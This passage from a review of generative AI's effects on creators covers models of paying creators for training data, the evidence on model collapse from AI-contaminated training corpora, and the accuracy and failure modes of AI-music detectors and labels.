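which gives P = $62.50. Nobody pays that for a picture worth at most $40, so the weaker creator sells nothing. That creator still receives about $7,600, half of the creators' share of AI revenue.

The table shows the results, with amounts in the last five rows rounded to the nearest $100. Creators' income is net of the cost of staying, and total surplus is the sum of the four rows above it.

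| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Better creator's income | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Consumer surplus | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |
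| Platform's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Total surplus | $23,500 | $51,900 | $54,400 |

Luo and colleagues prove that payment makes both creators better off, makes customers worse off, and raises total surplus throughout the range of values they consider. Total surplus rises because more customers get pictures that match their tastes exactly. Customers lose because creators' pictures cost more, and anyone who switches to an AI picture pays its full value. The AI pictures have the same price and quality with or without payment, so the extra displacement comes entirely from the payment rule.

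In this example, the platform earns $4,000 less if it pays, so it would pay only if the law required it. If the cost of staying were twice as high, the platform would have to protect more of the weaker creator's sales and would earn about $35,300 if it didn't pay. It would then choose to pay.

### The assumptions behind the result

In the model, each of two creators controls half the data that matters, but a marketplace with hundreds of thousands of contributors can lose any one of them with little effect. Unless many would leave together, such a platform could refuse to pay them and still let AI-generated work displace their sales. Creators would then lose those sales with or without payment, so they would clearly be better off being paid. The model also assumes that the data leaves with the creator. Luo and colleagues justify this with cases in which a training licence expires or the platform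 needs a flow of new work. The assumption fits less well if a generator has already learned enough from old pictures.

Customers do so badly partly because everyone in the model values an AI picture at exactly $55, which lets the platform capture all of that value. Customers would keep more of the gain if some valued it at $80, or if a rival offered a similar generator for $20. The model includes general-purpose AI from outside the platform, but only as an option worth nothing to customers.

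The main result depends less on how easy the generator is to use. The effort of writing prompts makes AI pictures worth less to customers, but in the example the weaker creator regains sales only when that effort costs more than about $36 per picture. How the platform divides the payment also matters. With an equal split, the weaker creator would still receive about $4,300 even if their own pictures added almost nothing to the generator's quality. If the platform paid by contribution, that creator might leave.

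In the model, creators decide only whether to stay and whether to share their work, not how much to make or how good to make it. This is the largest omission for the supply of training data, because the model can show that payment keeps creators as data suppliers but not that they go on producing work worth training on. Under an equal split, both creators in the example get about $7,600 from AI revenue, although the better one has higher costs. A creator who no longer has many customers would have good reason to spend less on new work.

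Creators in the model also care only about money. The Unsplash photographers were giving their pictures away, and many still held back new work when the site released some pictures for AI training. People who object to AI training itself may not return even if they are offered a share of the revenue.

### Paying for successful works instead of data

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, reaches a more favourable conclusion by modelling payments for something else. In this model, outside companies supply the generator, and the platform earns money only when its users like what creators post. A creator can make something by hand, which costs money, or post whatever the generator produces, which is free. The generator makes too much of some kinds of work and too little of others, so users with neglected tastes find less to like and the platform loses revenue.

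The platform responds by paying a fixed bonus to any work that earns more than a certain amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handmade picture in a neglected style earns $12 and costs $8 to make, for a profit of $4. An AI picture earns $5 on average and costs nothing, so the creator uses AI. If the platform then adds $3 for every picture that earns at least $10, the profit on the handmade picture rises to $7. If one AI picture in ten is in a neglected style and earns the bonus, the average profit on AI pictures rises only to $5.30, so the creator goes back to making pictures by hand. As others do the same, the neglected styles fill up and each picture in them earns less, until both options are equally profitable.

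When a platform pays a bonus based on what a work earns, human creators make more work, and the platform's profit rises because more users find something they like. The platform doesn't need an AI detector, because the bonus doesn't depend on how a work was made. Shutterstock's contributor fund instead divides money by how much each contributor has supplied, and Chaimanowong warns that such schemes could encourage people to submit AI images in bulk.

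The two models disagree mainly because their platforms sell and pay for different things. The platform in the model of Luo and colleagues sells AI pictures itself and pays creators whether or not anyone buys their work, so it can accept losing sales of that work. Chaimanowong's platform does not sell AI works, and it pays only for works that find an audience. Chaimanowong's result depends on creators being unable to steer the generator easily towards neglected styles. If they could, they would collect the bonus with AI pictures, and handmade ones would lose their advantage.

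Payment could also fail because creators have too little bargaining power. Dai and colleagues model a dominant AI company that buys work from creators who each own full rights to it. The company pays too little to encourage as much effort as society would want, and it underpays the most original creators by the most because it prefers representative data. They propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators together and pays each according to their contribution. This solves both problems in their model, but only because the intermediary is fully informed and acts faithfully for the creators. Ai and colleagues find that data brokers, which buy from creators and sell to platforms, lower both the platform's revenue and total welfare. This happens because large public contracts reveal how much the platform and the broker value the work, which distorts creators' incentives. A collecting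 society that already represents its members is closer to the intermediary Dai and colleagues propose than to a data broker.

Ai and colleagues also prove that a platform meeting demand at the lowest cost would keep buying some human work in every field. The generator can't produce anything without human examples, and in their model the first few works in any field are cheap to obtain. The theorem guarantees only that the amount stays above zero, so there could still be far fewer working creators than today.

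## Whether models trained on a mixed web get worse

Even if people keep writing as much as before, developers who copy the web now collect AI text along with human work. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contain AI text. Many people expect this to make later models worse. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) repeats the nickname "Habsburg AI", which compares models trained on other models' output to an inbred dynasty. The mathematics behind model collapse is sound, but the outcome depends on whether new data replace old data or add to them. Researchers also use "model collapse" to mean several different kinds of damage.

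### How rare material disappears

A generative model learns roughly how often things occur in its training corpus and produces new examples at similar rates, so something rare may not appear in its output. Suppose only one document in a corpus of 1 million, a recipe, is in a small dialect, and a model that has learned the corpus perfectly writes 1 million new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them is in the dialect, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37. If that happens, a model trained only on those documents can't learn that the dialect exists, and neither can any model trained only on its output.

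The table shows the chance that the dialect has vanished if every model learns only from 1 million documents by its predecessor.

| Dialect documents at the start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

These figures would be nearly the same for a corpus of 1 billion documents, because the risk depends on the number of documents in the dialect and hardly at all on the size of the rest of the corpus.

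In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this statistical approximation error and treat it as the main cause of model collapse. Two other kinds of error can add to it. A model may be too simple for the data, as when fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks, or the training method may favour some solutions over others. Such errors can also lead a model to produce things that were never in the original data.

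### Collapse in one dimension

The loss is easy to calculate for a normal distribution, the bell curve. A "model" here is just an estimated mean and variance. The first model estimates them from n real values, and each later model estimates them from n values drawn from the previous model's curve. Maximum likelihood, a standard method, chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Its estimate of the variance is

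s² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the sample's own average. The values in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so s² is slightly too small on average:

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

where σ² is the variance of the curve that produced the sample. After k generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^k times the original. With n = 100, each generation loses 1%, and after 100 generations about 37% is left (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). In a curve that narrow, the share of values more than two original standard deviations from the centre falls from 4.6% to about 0.1%.

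Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel out, so a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 96% of the original variance. The average across many runs stays at 100% only because a few runs end with a very large variance. The table gives the variance left after 100 generations of 100 values each.

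| | Average of all runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by n | 37% | about 13% |
| Dividing by n − 1 | 100% | about 36% |

Averages therefore make the process look milder than it usually is. The mean also drifts, because each model's estimate of it is slightly off and the next model starts from that estimate. With maximum likelihood estimation, the final mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from the true one, so the last model produces a narrow range of values around the wrong mean.

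This process is very slow when samples are large. With n = 1 million, 100 generations remove only 0.01% of the expected variance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar calculation for a model that copies the frequencies of separate outcomes. They conclude that with as much data as the web holds, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse, in which only one outcome is left. This result does not rule out the early loss of rare material, such as a dialect that appears in five documents.

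### Language models trained on their own output

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in Nature. They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens in the training set and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

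The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When each new model trained only on the previous model's output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round of training, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

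The paper's best-known example starts from a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, the model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some errors it would never have made.

The setup probably exaggerates the loss of variety. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so they avoided unusual wording even where they had learned it. The worst models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence that replacing all the data does harm, and its 10% version suggests that keeping some real data prevents most of that harm.

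### Adding synthetic data to the old data

The existing web stays available after a company trains a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore tested both replacing the training data in each generation and accumulating it, so that each model learns from the original data and everything earlier models produced.

They explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts an outcome by giving each of d inputs a weight. The first model estimates the weights from T real examples, whose outcomes include random noise with variance σ². Its expected squared error is

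v = σ² × d / (T − d − 1)

With invented values of σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 1,011, v is 0.01. The fitted model then produces new outcomes for the same inputs, again with random noise. Let eᵢ be the error that the noise in batch i causes in the weights.

If each batch replaces the last, the second model inherits e₁ and adds e₂, and the nth model has a total error of e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. These errors are independent, so their expected squares add up to n × v, which grows without limit as n increases.

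If the batches accumulate, the nth model learns from n batches of equal size with the same inputs, so its weights are the average of the weights that each batch would give. The first n − 1 batches together give the previous model's weights, wₙ₋₁. The newest batch came from that model and gives wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The average is

wₙ = [(n − 1) × wₙ₋₁ + wₙ₋₁ + eₙ] / n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

Batch i therefore adds only eᵢ/i to the error, which contributes v/i² to the expected squared error. The total is

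v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of v. Each model in the middle column learns from as much data as its counterpart in the last column, but all of that data comes from the previous model.

| Generation | Replaced | Replaced by ever larger batches | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
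| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

Adding more data does not stop the error from growing unless the older data is also kept. In this model, accumulating synthetic data keeps the error bounded but adds no new information. If all 100 batches had been real, the error would have fallen to about v/100. With synthetic data, the final error is more than 160 times that.

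Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Prediction error rose over the generations when each model's output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. TinyStories is an odd stand-in for human writing, though, because it is itself synthetic and has few of the dialects and obscure facts that collapse should remove first.

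The researchers also tested models that generate the shapes of molecules and got much the same result over eight generations. But an image model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces slowly got worse even when the data accumulated. It still varied major features such as gender, but apparently stopped producing details such as glasses.

### Small shares of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether mixing in real data is enough. They also use linear regression, but in their model the synthetic examples are systematically wrong instead of just noisy. If n is now the total number of examples and p the synthetic share, the expected error with plenty of data is approximately

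σ² × d/n + p² × c²

where c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones. A larger corpus shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at p² × c² however much data the developer adds. For example, with σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1:

| Synthetic share | Lowest possible error | Examples needed before this equals the ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
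| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 24% | 0.058 | about 1,700 |

Dohmatob and colleagues write that "as little as 1%" of synthetic data can cause collapse, and a review, *Context Collapse* (2026), gives their figure as 0.1%. Neither figure is a threshold, because in the formula any fixed share above zero sets a minimum for the model's error. That minimum is proportional to the square of the share, so at 1% it is 10,000 times lower than for purely synthetic data and matters only to a developer whose model is already extremely accurate.

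The formula also assumes that the errors in synthetic data stay the same size even when models improve. If a better generator halves their typical size, c² falls by three-quarters. Developers can also give synthetic examples less weight if they can identify them. Dohmatob and colleagues show that with plenty of real data, the best weight for synthetic data in their model is close to zero.

Their experiments only partly support the theory. Networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits stopped improving when some labels came from another network. Small language models trained on children's stories improved more slowly when some of the stories were synthetic, but the researchers did not observe the plateau they expected. Larger language models coped better than smaller ones with less than about 10 billion tokens of purely synthetic text, and worse with more than 30 billion.

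### Eight meanings of model collapse

The theorems of Gerstgrasser and colleagues and of Dohmatob and colleagues can both be true because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error keeps growing from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it collapses if more data stop reducing its error. A model whose error stays at 1.64 times its original value forever has collapsed only by the second definition.

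Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three concern average error and require either any rise, a catastrophic rise or growth without limit. Four concern changes in the output, namely less variety, lost or blurred categories, missing rare cases, and invented cases. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from extra data. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe a dispute over StyleGAN2, an image generator. Other researchers had trained it on faces and its own output, and a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. Those researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulating data avoids collapse.

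Schaeffer and colleagues weigh studies by how realistic they are and conclude that average performance is unlikely to fail catastrophically but that models will lose some rare material. How much they will lose, and how fast, is unclear. Two of the four authors also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the paper is not a neutral verdict on that dispute, but it does concede the loss of rare material, which is the point that matters most to speakers of small dialects.

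The source of synthetic data may also matter more than whether a model learns from such data at all. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) models a network of systems that learn from one another. In this network, a system can train entirely on another's output without collapsing, provided that the other system learns only from stable sources. Developers who deliberately generate training data rely on a similar condition, since they choose the generator and usually run it once.

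### Training data generated on purpose

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, ran the largest experiment on mixing synthetic and web text, reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Some mixtures included web pages that an existing model had rewritten as clear prose or as questions and answers. Others included textbook chapters that the model had written from scratch on topics taken from the web. The table compares 1-billion-parameter models trained with synthetic text to models trained on web text alone.

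| Synthetic text | 33% of the mixture | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web pages | better | better | no clear gain |
| Textbook chapters | better after about 20 billion tokens | worse | much worse |

Models trained on enough data, one-third of it rewritten pages, reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text was about 30%, while for textbook chapters it was often below 5% in the smaller tests. These results contradict the idea that synthetic data always makes a model worse, but the failures with textbook chapters resemble what theories of collapse predict.

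The difference is probably because a rewritten page still contains what a person wrote, while a generated chapter contains only what the generator had already learned in training. Rewriting may also help because so much of the web is badly written. The team compared its mixtures with unfiltered web text, so the gain over a carefully filtered corpus could be much smaller.

A generator with 8 billion parameters produced more useful rewritten text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better and sometimes did worse. A high share of synthetic text also seemed to hurt larger trained models more. The biggest model in the study is still small by current standards, and the study covers only one generation, so it can't show what happens when the next generator is trained on a corpus that already contains rewritten text.

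Experiments with deliberately generated text are also a poor guide to what happens when AI text enters a corpus by accident. Kang and colleagues knew which documents were synthetic, chose the prompts and controlled the share of synthetic text. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier studies found that adding synthetic data naively may cause models to collapse, while careful selection can reduce that risk or even improve them. A developer who crawls the web gets whatever site owners chose to publish. Some owners check and correct AI text first, which adds human judgement, and others publish it unread.

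### Filters, cut-off dates and licences

Corpus builders mostly filter for quality, not for human authorship. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb's builders reduced 96 Common Crawl snapshots to 15 trillion tokens, keeping the processing steps that raised test models' benchmark scores. Filters chosen this way can remove AI-generated spam, but a fluent AI article may pass them more easily than a person's clumsy but original one.

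*Anti-AI in the Wild* found only one nonsense page in FineWeb in a search of over 443 million documents, although Common Crawl had captured 36 such pages in the same crawls. The paper still recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from, because surface quality is not a reliable guide.

Other researchers look for signs of AI in a corpus as a whole. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala and Namburi (2026) combine three signs: a smaller vocabulary, missing rare phrases, and how much several models differ in their ability to predict the text. When they fine-tuned models on contaminated data, they found no loss of accuracy that filtering could repair. They warn that removing more text than is synthetic can do harm. Their tests were small and used only one generation of synthetic text, so the results do not rule out damage in large corpora.

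Developers can also favour well-known sites, where AI text is less common. But Visokay and colleagues' two least linked-to groups of sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and an Elks Lodge in Florida. A developer who avoids such sites loses the writing of many people who cover local or obscure subjects. Filtering this way could therefore cause some of the same loss as model collapse.

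A simpler approach is to use only text from before late 2022, which contains hardly any output from language models. Shumailov and colleagues think access to such text could give established companies a "first mover advantage". That advantage is limited for public web text, since FineWeb's builders could still use years of old crawls. It is larger for records of what people type into chatbots, which outsiders cannot crawl. A cut-off also excludes everything people have learned or written about since.

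Licensed archives, such as The Wall Street Journal's, can supply newer material with a known date and publisher. A licence does not guarantee human authorship, since some newspapers now publish AI-assisted articles, but the licensee can at least hold an editor to a contract. Newspapers contain little dialect, hobbyists' advice or other informal writing, so an archive cannot match the range of the open web.

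### General decline, lost variety and recent facts

The evidence is much stronger for a loss of variety than for a general decline. Models have kept improving since 2022 even as AI text has spread across the web, so contamination has not caused the collapse in overall performance that some people predicted. It may still have slowed improvement, since gains from more computing power, better training methods and more data generated deliberately for training could hide some harm. A direct test would be to train two large models on recent web text, one with the AI-generated pages and one with human pages in their place, but no such study appears to be public.

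Benchmark scores can also miss damage, because they mostly test whether a model answers common kinds of question correctly. A model can do so even if its prose is bland and it has lost the ability to use a dialect. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of English-French language models, reports that choosing well-written text improved the models' writing more than their benchmark scores. Its developers also found benchmark questions in ordinary training corpora and think that popular quality filters probably favour pages that contain them. Scores could then rise because a model was trained on the questions.

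Overlap with benchmarks does not seem to explain the benefits of rewritten text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked generated documents for ten-word sequences that also appeared in its benchmarks. In the worst case, it found them in 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%.

Language models produce less varied text than people do, and different companies' models increasingly resemble one another, according to research summarised in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026). But the cause most consistently identified in those studies is post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and follow instructions. A chatbot can therefore write in a narrow style even if people wrote its entire training corpus. When that narrow output reaches the web, it could reduce the variety of text available to later models.

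Human editing may limit that effect. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) studied 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. After language models arrived, one measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9%, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. But the share of four-word phrases that papers had in common rose by about a tenth, so the papers became more alike in that respect. Researchers who revise their own papers are not typical of people who publish AI text, and conference papers contain little dialect that could be lost.

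There is less evidence about minority languages and styles. Kang and colleagues found that their synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than web text. Their models did worse on words that were common in the test material but rare or missing in the training data, including Danish and Turkish ones. This shows how a narrower corpus can harm speakers of less common languages while average performance improves, but not that AI text on the web has already done so. The experiments with faces suggest that images can lose minor details even when developers keep all the old data. There seem to be no tests of repeated training on generated songs, so nobody knows whether a song generator would lose rare genres in the same way.

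Recent facts are a separate problem because keeping old data doesn't help with them. A 2019 crawl holds plenty of human writing about the French Revolution but none about a programming library released in 2026. A model has to learn about the library from new pages, and about half of new English-language articles are now AI-generated. If programmers also discuss the library with chatbots instead of on Stack Overflow, there may be few human accounts of it. An early mistake could then spread from one AI article to the next, with no older writing to check it against.

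Developers can keep AI writing out of a model by training it only on text from before 2022, but a chatbot that uses the model will still draw on AI writing when it searches the web for newer information. *RAG Collapse* (2026) classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% of those it cited in June. The share was higher for questions about particular entities (45.8% in June) than for editorial questions (27.5%).

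## How well AI-generated work can be detected and what labels do

Most figures for how much AI-generated work there is come from detectors, including Deezer's 90,000 tracks a day and the estimate that half of new web articles are AI-generated. Platforms also need to recognise AI works before they can label them or keep them out of recommendations. Software can identify an unedited song from a familiar generator very reliably, but it does much worse on altered tracks, songs from new generators and songs people made with AI help.

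### Traces in sound and in text

Most song generators first produce a compressed version of a track, with few samples per second, which a decoder then expands into a full recording. The decoder fills the gaps between samples by repeatedly applying the same small pattern, which adds faint peaks of energy at evenly spaced frequencies. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) explains where the peaks fall. If one step turns 6,000 samples a second into 48,000, the peaks appear at multiples of 6,000 Hz up to half the new rate, so at 6, 12, 18 and 24 kHz. Their positions depend on the network's design, not on the music it learned from.

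Deezer researchers published a detector in 2025 that uses these peaks. It averages the strength of each frequency over the track, which blurs the music but not the peaks. It then subtracts a smooth baseline and passes what remains between 5 and 16 kHz to a simple classifier. Deezer says its commercial tool also relies on traces that are usually inaudible. These traces differ between generators, so the tool can identify which model made a song. Other detectors are neural networks that learn from thousands of examples which features distinguish AI-generated music from human-made music.

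Text has no equivalent of these peaks, because a text file contains only characters. A text detector has to judge the wording, using patterns learned from human-written and machine-written passages. A person may happen to write like a chatbot, and someone who rewrites a chatbot's sentences removes the evidence. Short passages also give a detector little evidence. Even so, the detectors in Graphite's studies of web articles wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of human-written articles as AI-generated.

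### What small error rates mean at scale

Deezer says its tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss

90,000 × 2/1,000 = 180 AI tracks

and wrongly flag fewer than

90,000 × 1/10,000 = 9 human tracks.

With a false positive rate of 1%, the second number would be 900 a day, or about 330,000 a year.

Even 900 mistakes are only 1% of that day's flags, because half the uploads are AI-generated. The proportion would be much higher in an old catalogue. Suppose a service scans 1 million tracks, of which 1,000 are AI-generated. If a detector catches 998 of the AI-generated tracks and has a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9,990 human tracks, so about 91% of its flags are wrong. At Deezer's stated false positive rate, it would flag fewer than 100 human tracks.

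Deezer applies its AI tag to whole albums to reduce errors further. This helps if an album needs more than one flagged song to be tagged. But errors on the same album are unlikely to be independent, since an artist who uses the same synthesizer and effects throughout may trigger the detector repeatedly.

### Independent tests

Deezer has published no details of the test behind its stated rates. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent comparison and tested 11 detectors on a collection of over 361,000 tracks. The detectors included the method that Deezer's researchers published, but not the company's current tool. The table shows how often four detectors made mistakes. AST and ResNet18+Spec are neural networks that work from an image of a track's frequencies, and Ircam Amplify is a commercial service.

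| | Deezer's published method | AST | ResNet18+Spec | Ircam Amplify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tracks missed after MP3 compression | 12.3% | 24.9% | 0.9% | 63.6% |
| AI tracks missed after a change of pitch or tempo | 93.6% | 4.2% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| AI remixes of human songs missed | 36.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 39.6% |
| Human tracks from before 2010 wrongly flagged | 5.6% | 20.2% | over 40% | – |

The last row matters most to musicians. Those 8,672 tracks are older than any modern song generator, so every flag was a mistake. ResNet18+Spec was almost perfect on music from the same sources as its training data, but it flagged over 40% of these unfamiliar songs. Deezer's method flagged 5.6% of them, and at that rate it would wrongly flag about 5,000 tracks on a day with 90,000 human-made ones.

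That does not refute Deezer's claim of fewer than nine, because Liu and colleagues trained the method on their own data and tested ten-second excerpts, while Deezer can use more music and longer recordings. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), who work at Deezer, rebuilt the same method with different training music and found no false positives in two test sets, though their AI tracks were simulated. The false positive rate evidently depends heavily on how well the training music matches what people upload.

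Test collections can also contain mislabeled tracks. *IncrementDET* (2026) reports suspicious tracks in supposedly human music from Jamendo, a site that supplied about half of the human songs in Liu and colleagues' main test. Suppose a developer has 100,000 "human" test tracks, of which 100 are AI-generated and get the highest scores. To flag only 1 track in 10,000, or 10 in total, the developer must set the threshold above the scores of 90 of those 100, and the detector will then miss about 90% of similar AI songs.

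### New generators and altered audio

A detector that hasn't been retrained can fail on new versions of a generator. Results from Dugelay and colleagues imply that SpecTTTra, a detector trained on older songs from the generators Suno and Udio, caught nearly every track from Suno 3.5 but only about 23% of those from Suno 5. Liu and colleagues found that some neural networks did much better, often scoring above 95% on a generator left out of their training. Deezer's published method missed many tracks from several generators it wasn't trained on. Deezer says it can add a generator to its tool once it has examples of that generator's output.

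Altering a track to evade detection is easier than building a new generator. Playing a song 5% faster moves a peak at 6 kHz to 6.3 kHz and one at 12 kHz to 12.6 kHz, so a detector that checks fixed frequencies misses them. After random speed changes, the published method caught about 0.4% of Suno 5 tracks.

Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, solved this by plotting frequencies on a logarithmic scale. A change of speed multiplies every frequency by the same factor, which on that scale moves the pattern sideways without changing its shape. Their detector slides a stored pattern along the scale until it fits. Trained on speed-changed songs, it caught about 98% of altered Suno 5 tracks and also estimated the size of the speed change. But after a pitch shift that preserved the song's length, it caught only about 16% at its normal threshold.

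Detectors can also mistake edited human-made songs for AI-generated ones. Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, trained a detector to separate AI versions of songs on YouTube from remixes and slowed-down or sped-up versions. It wrongly classed 28% of the ten-second clips of edited music as AI-generated. They had only about 420 training videos, so a large company could probably do better, but such errors are a problem on platforms where sped-up songs are popular.

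### Songs with human and AI parts

A detector designed for fully AI-generated music can misclassify AI-assisted songs as either fully AI-generated or human-made. To simulate AI-assisted songs, Rigaud and colleagues took 150 real songs and passed either the vocals or the backing through a neural codec, which compresses and rebuilds sound much as a generator's decoder does, then recombined the two. When vocals and backing were equally loud, the detector classed 98.7% of songs with real vocals and simulated AI backing as fully AI-generated, compared with 55.3% of songs with simulated AI vocals and real backing. The backing probably matters more because its drums and cymbals dominate the high frequencies that the detector measures.

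So someone who sings over a Suno backing track would probably get the same flag as someone who generated a whole song from one prompt. Separating the vocals from the backing first did not solve the problem, because the separation software spread the AI traces over both parts.

*How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) estimates the AI-generated share of a track's sound energy instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Its method detects AI-generated drums and guitars fairly well, vocals only partly and bass hardly at all. Even a perfect estimate would not measure a person's creative contribution, since loud AI drums could make up a larger share of the sound energy than a quiet melody that someone spent weeks writing. No audio detector of this kind can tell whether a person or AI wrote a tune that human musicians recorded.

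### Removals of human artists' music

In October 2026, many independent musicians complained that their songs had vanished from streaming services. In a widely read newsletter post, *The AI Purge Has Begun*, Gouveia (2026) blamed software that "can't tell who's human", but the available facts suggest a different cause for the removals at DistroKid.

Universal Music Group sued DistroKid on September 15, accusing the distributor of spreading unauthorised sped-up and slowed-down copies of its recordings and of flooding streaming services with AI "slop" (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). Universal says the suit "is not about" AI music that carries a clear label. DistroKid denies the claims and on December 4 asked the court to dismiss the case.

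Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, reports that many removal notices named only Universal as the complaining rights holder. The affected works included licensed cover versions and century-old recordings in the public domain. The musician McGwire lost six songs, one for allegedly sampling a track released two years after his own. DistroKid said it had removed "a very small number of recordings" in response to Universal's claims. ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that Josh Sahunta, a Nashville artist, had his royalties frozen and was not told what he had supposedly copied.

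These are copyright claims, some apparently mistaken, and there is no good evidence that an AI detector triggered them. Houghton thinks DistroKid has tightened its automated checks, but DistroKid has not confirmed that. Nobody outside the companies knows how many recordings "very small" refers to at a distributor that handles about 35,000 new tracks a day.

Other complaints do involve AI detection. Wieduwilt's *Real artist's song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music* describes how the distributor Ditto withdrew a song by the singer JKLN after flagging it as AI-generated. JKLN says she wrote, performed and mixed it herself. Side-Line's *After Bandcamp's 'No AI' ban* reports that Bandcamp can act on suspicion alone and that artists have lost whole catalogues. Both accounts rely mainly on what the artists say.

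Old recordings provide stronger evidence that detectors mistake human-made music for AI output. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that publicly available detectors have flagged electronic music from the 1980s, decades before Suno existed. These cases prove that false positives happen, but not how often. Synthesizers and drum machines may make them more likely. Dugelay and colleagues recommend that a person review each case, because a false accusation can do lasting damage to a musician's income and reputation.

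### Declarations and embedded marks

Apple and Spotify mainly ask suppliers to declare AI use. Apple introduced its Transparency Tags in March 2026, with separate tags for artwork, the sound recording, the composition and the music video. A label or distributor should use one when AI generated "a material portion" of that element. According to PPC Land (2026), Apple said it would require the tags on new deliveries, but its technical documentation called them optional and described no way of checking them. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that Spotify began testing its AI Credits in April 2026, also relying on labels and distributors to declare AI use.

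Uploaders can declare AI use that an audio detector would miss, such as AI-written lyrics sung by a person. Declarations also rarely lead to false accusations. But an honest uploader may lose listeners or royalties by declaring AI use, while a fraudster can leave the field blank. A service could use both methods and ask the uploader for an explanation when the detector's result contradicts the declaration.

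Generators can also mark their own output. A watermark is a signal hidden in the sound itself, while C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin. A valid mark is much better evidence than a detector's score. A missing mark proves little, because some generators don't add one and saving a file in another format can strip out the signed record.

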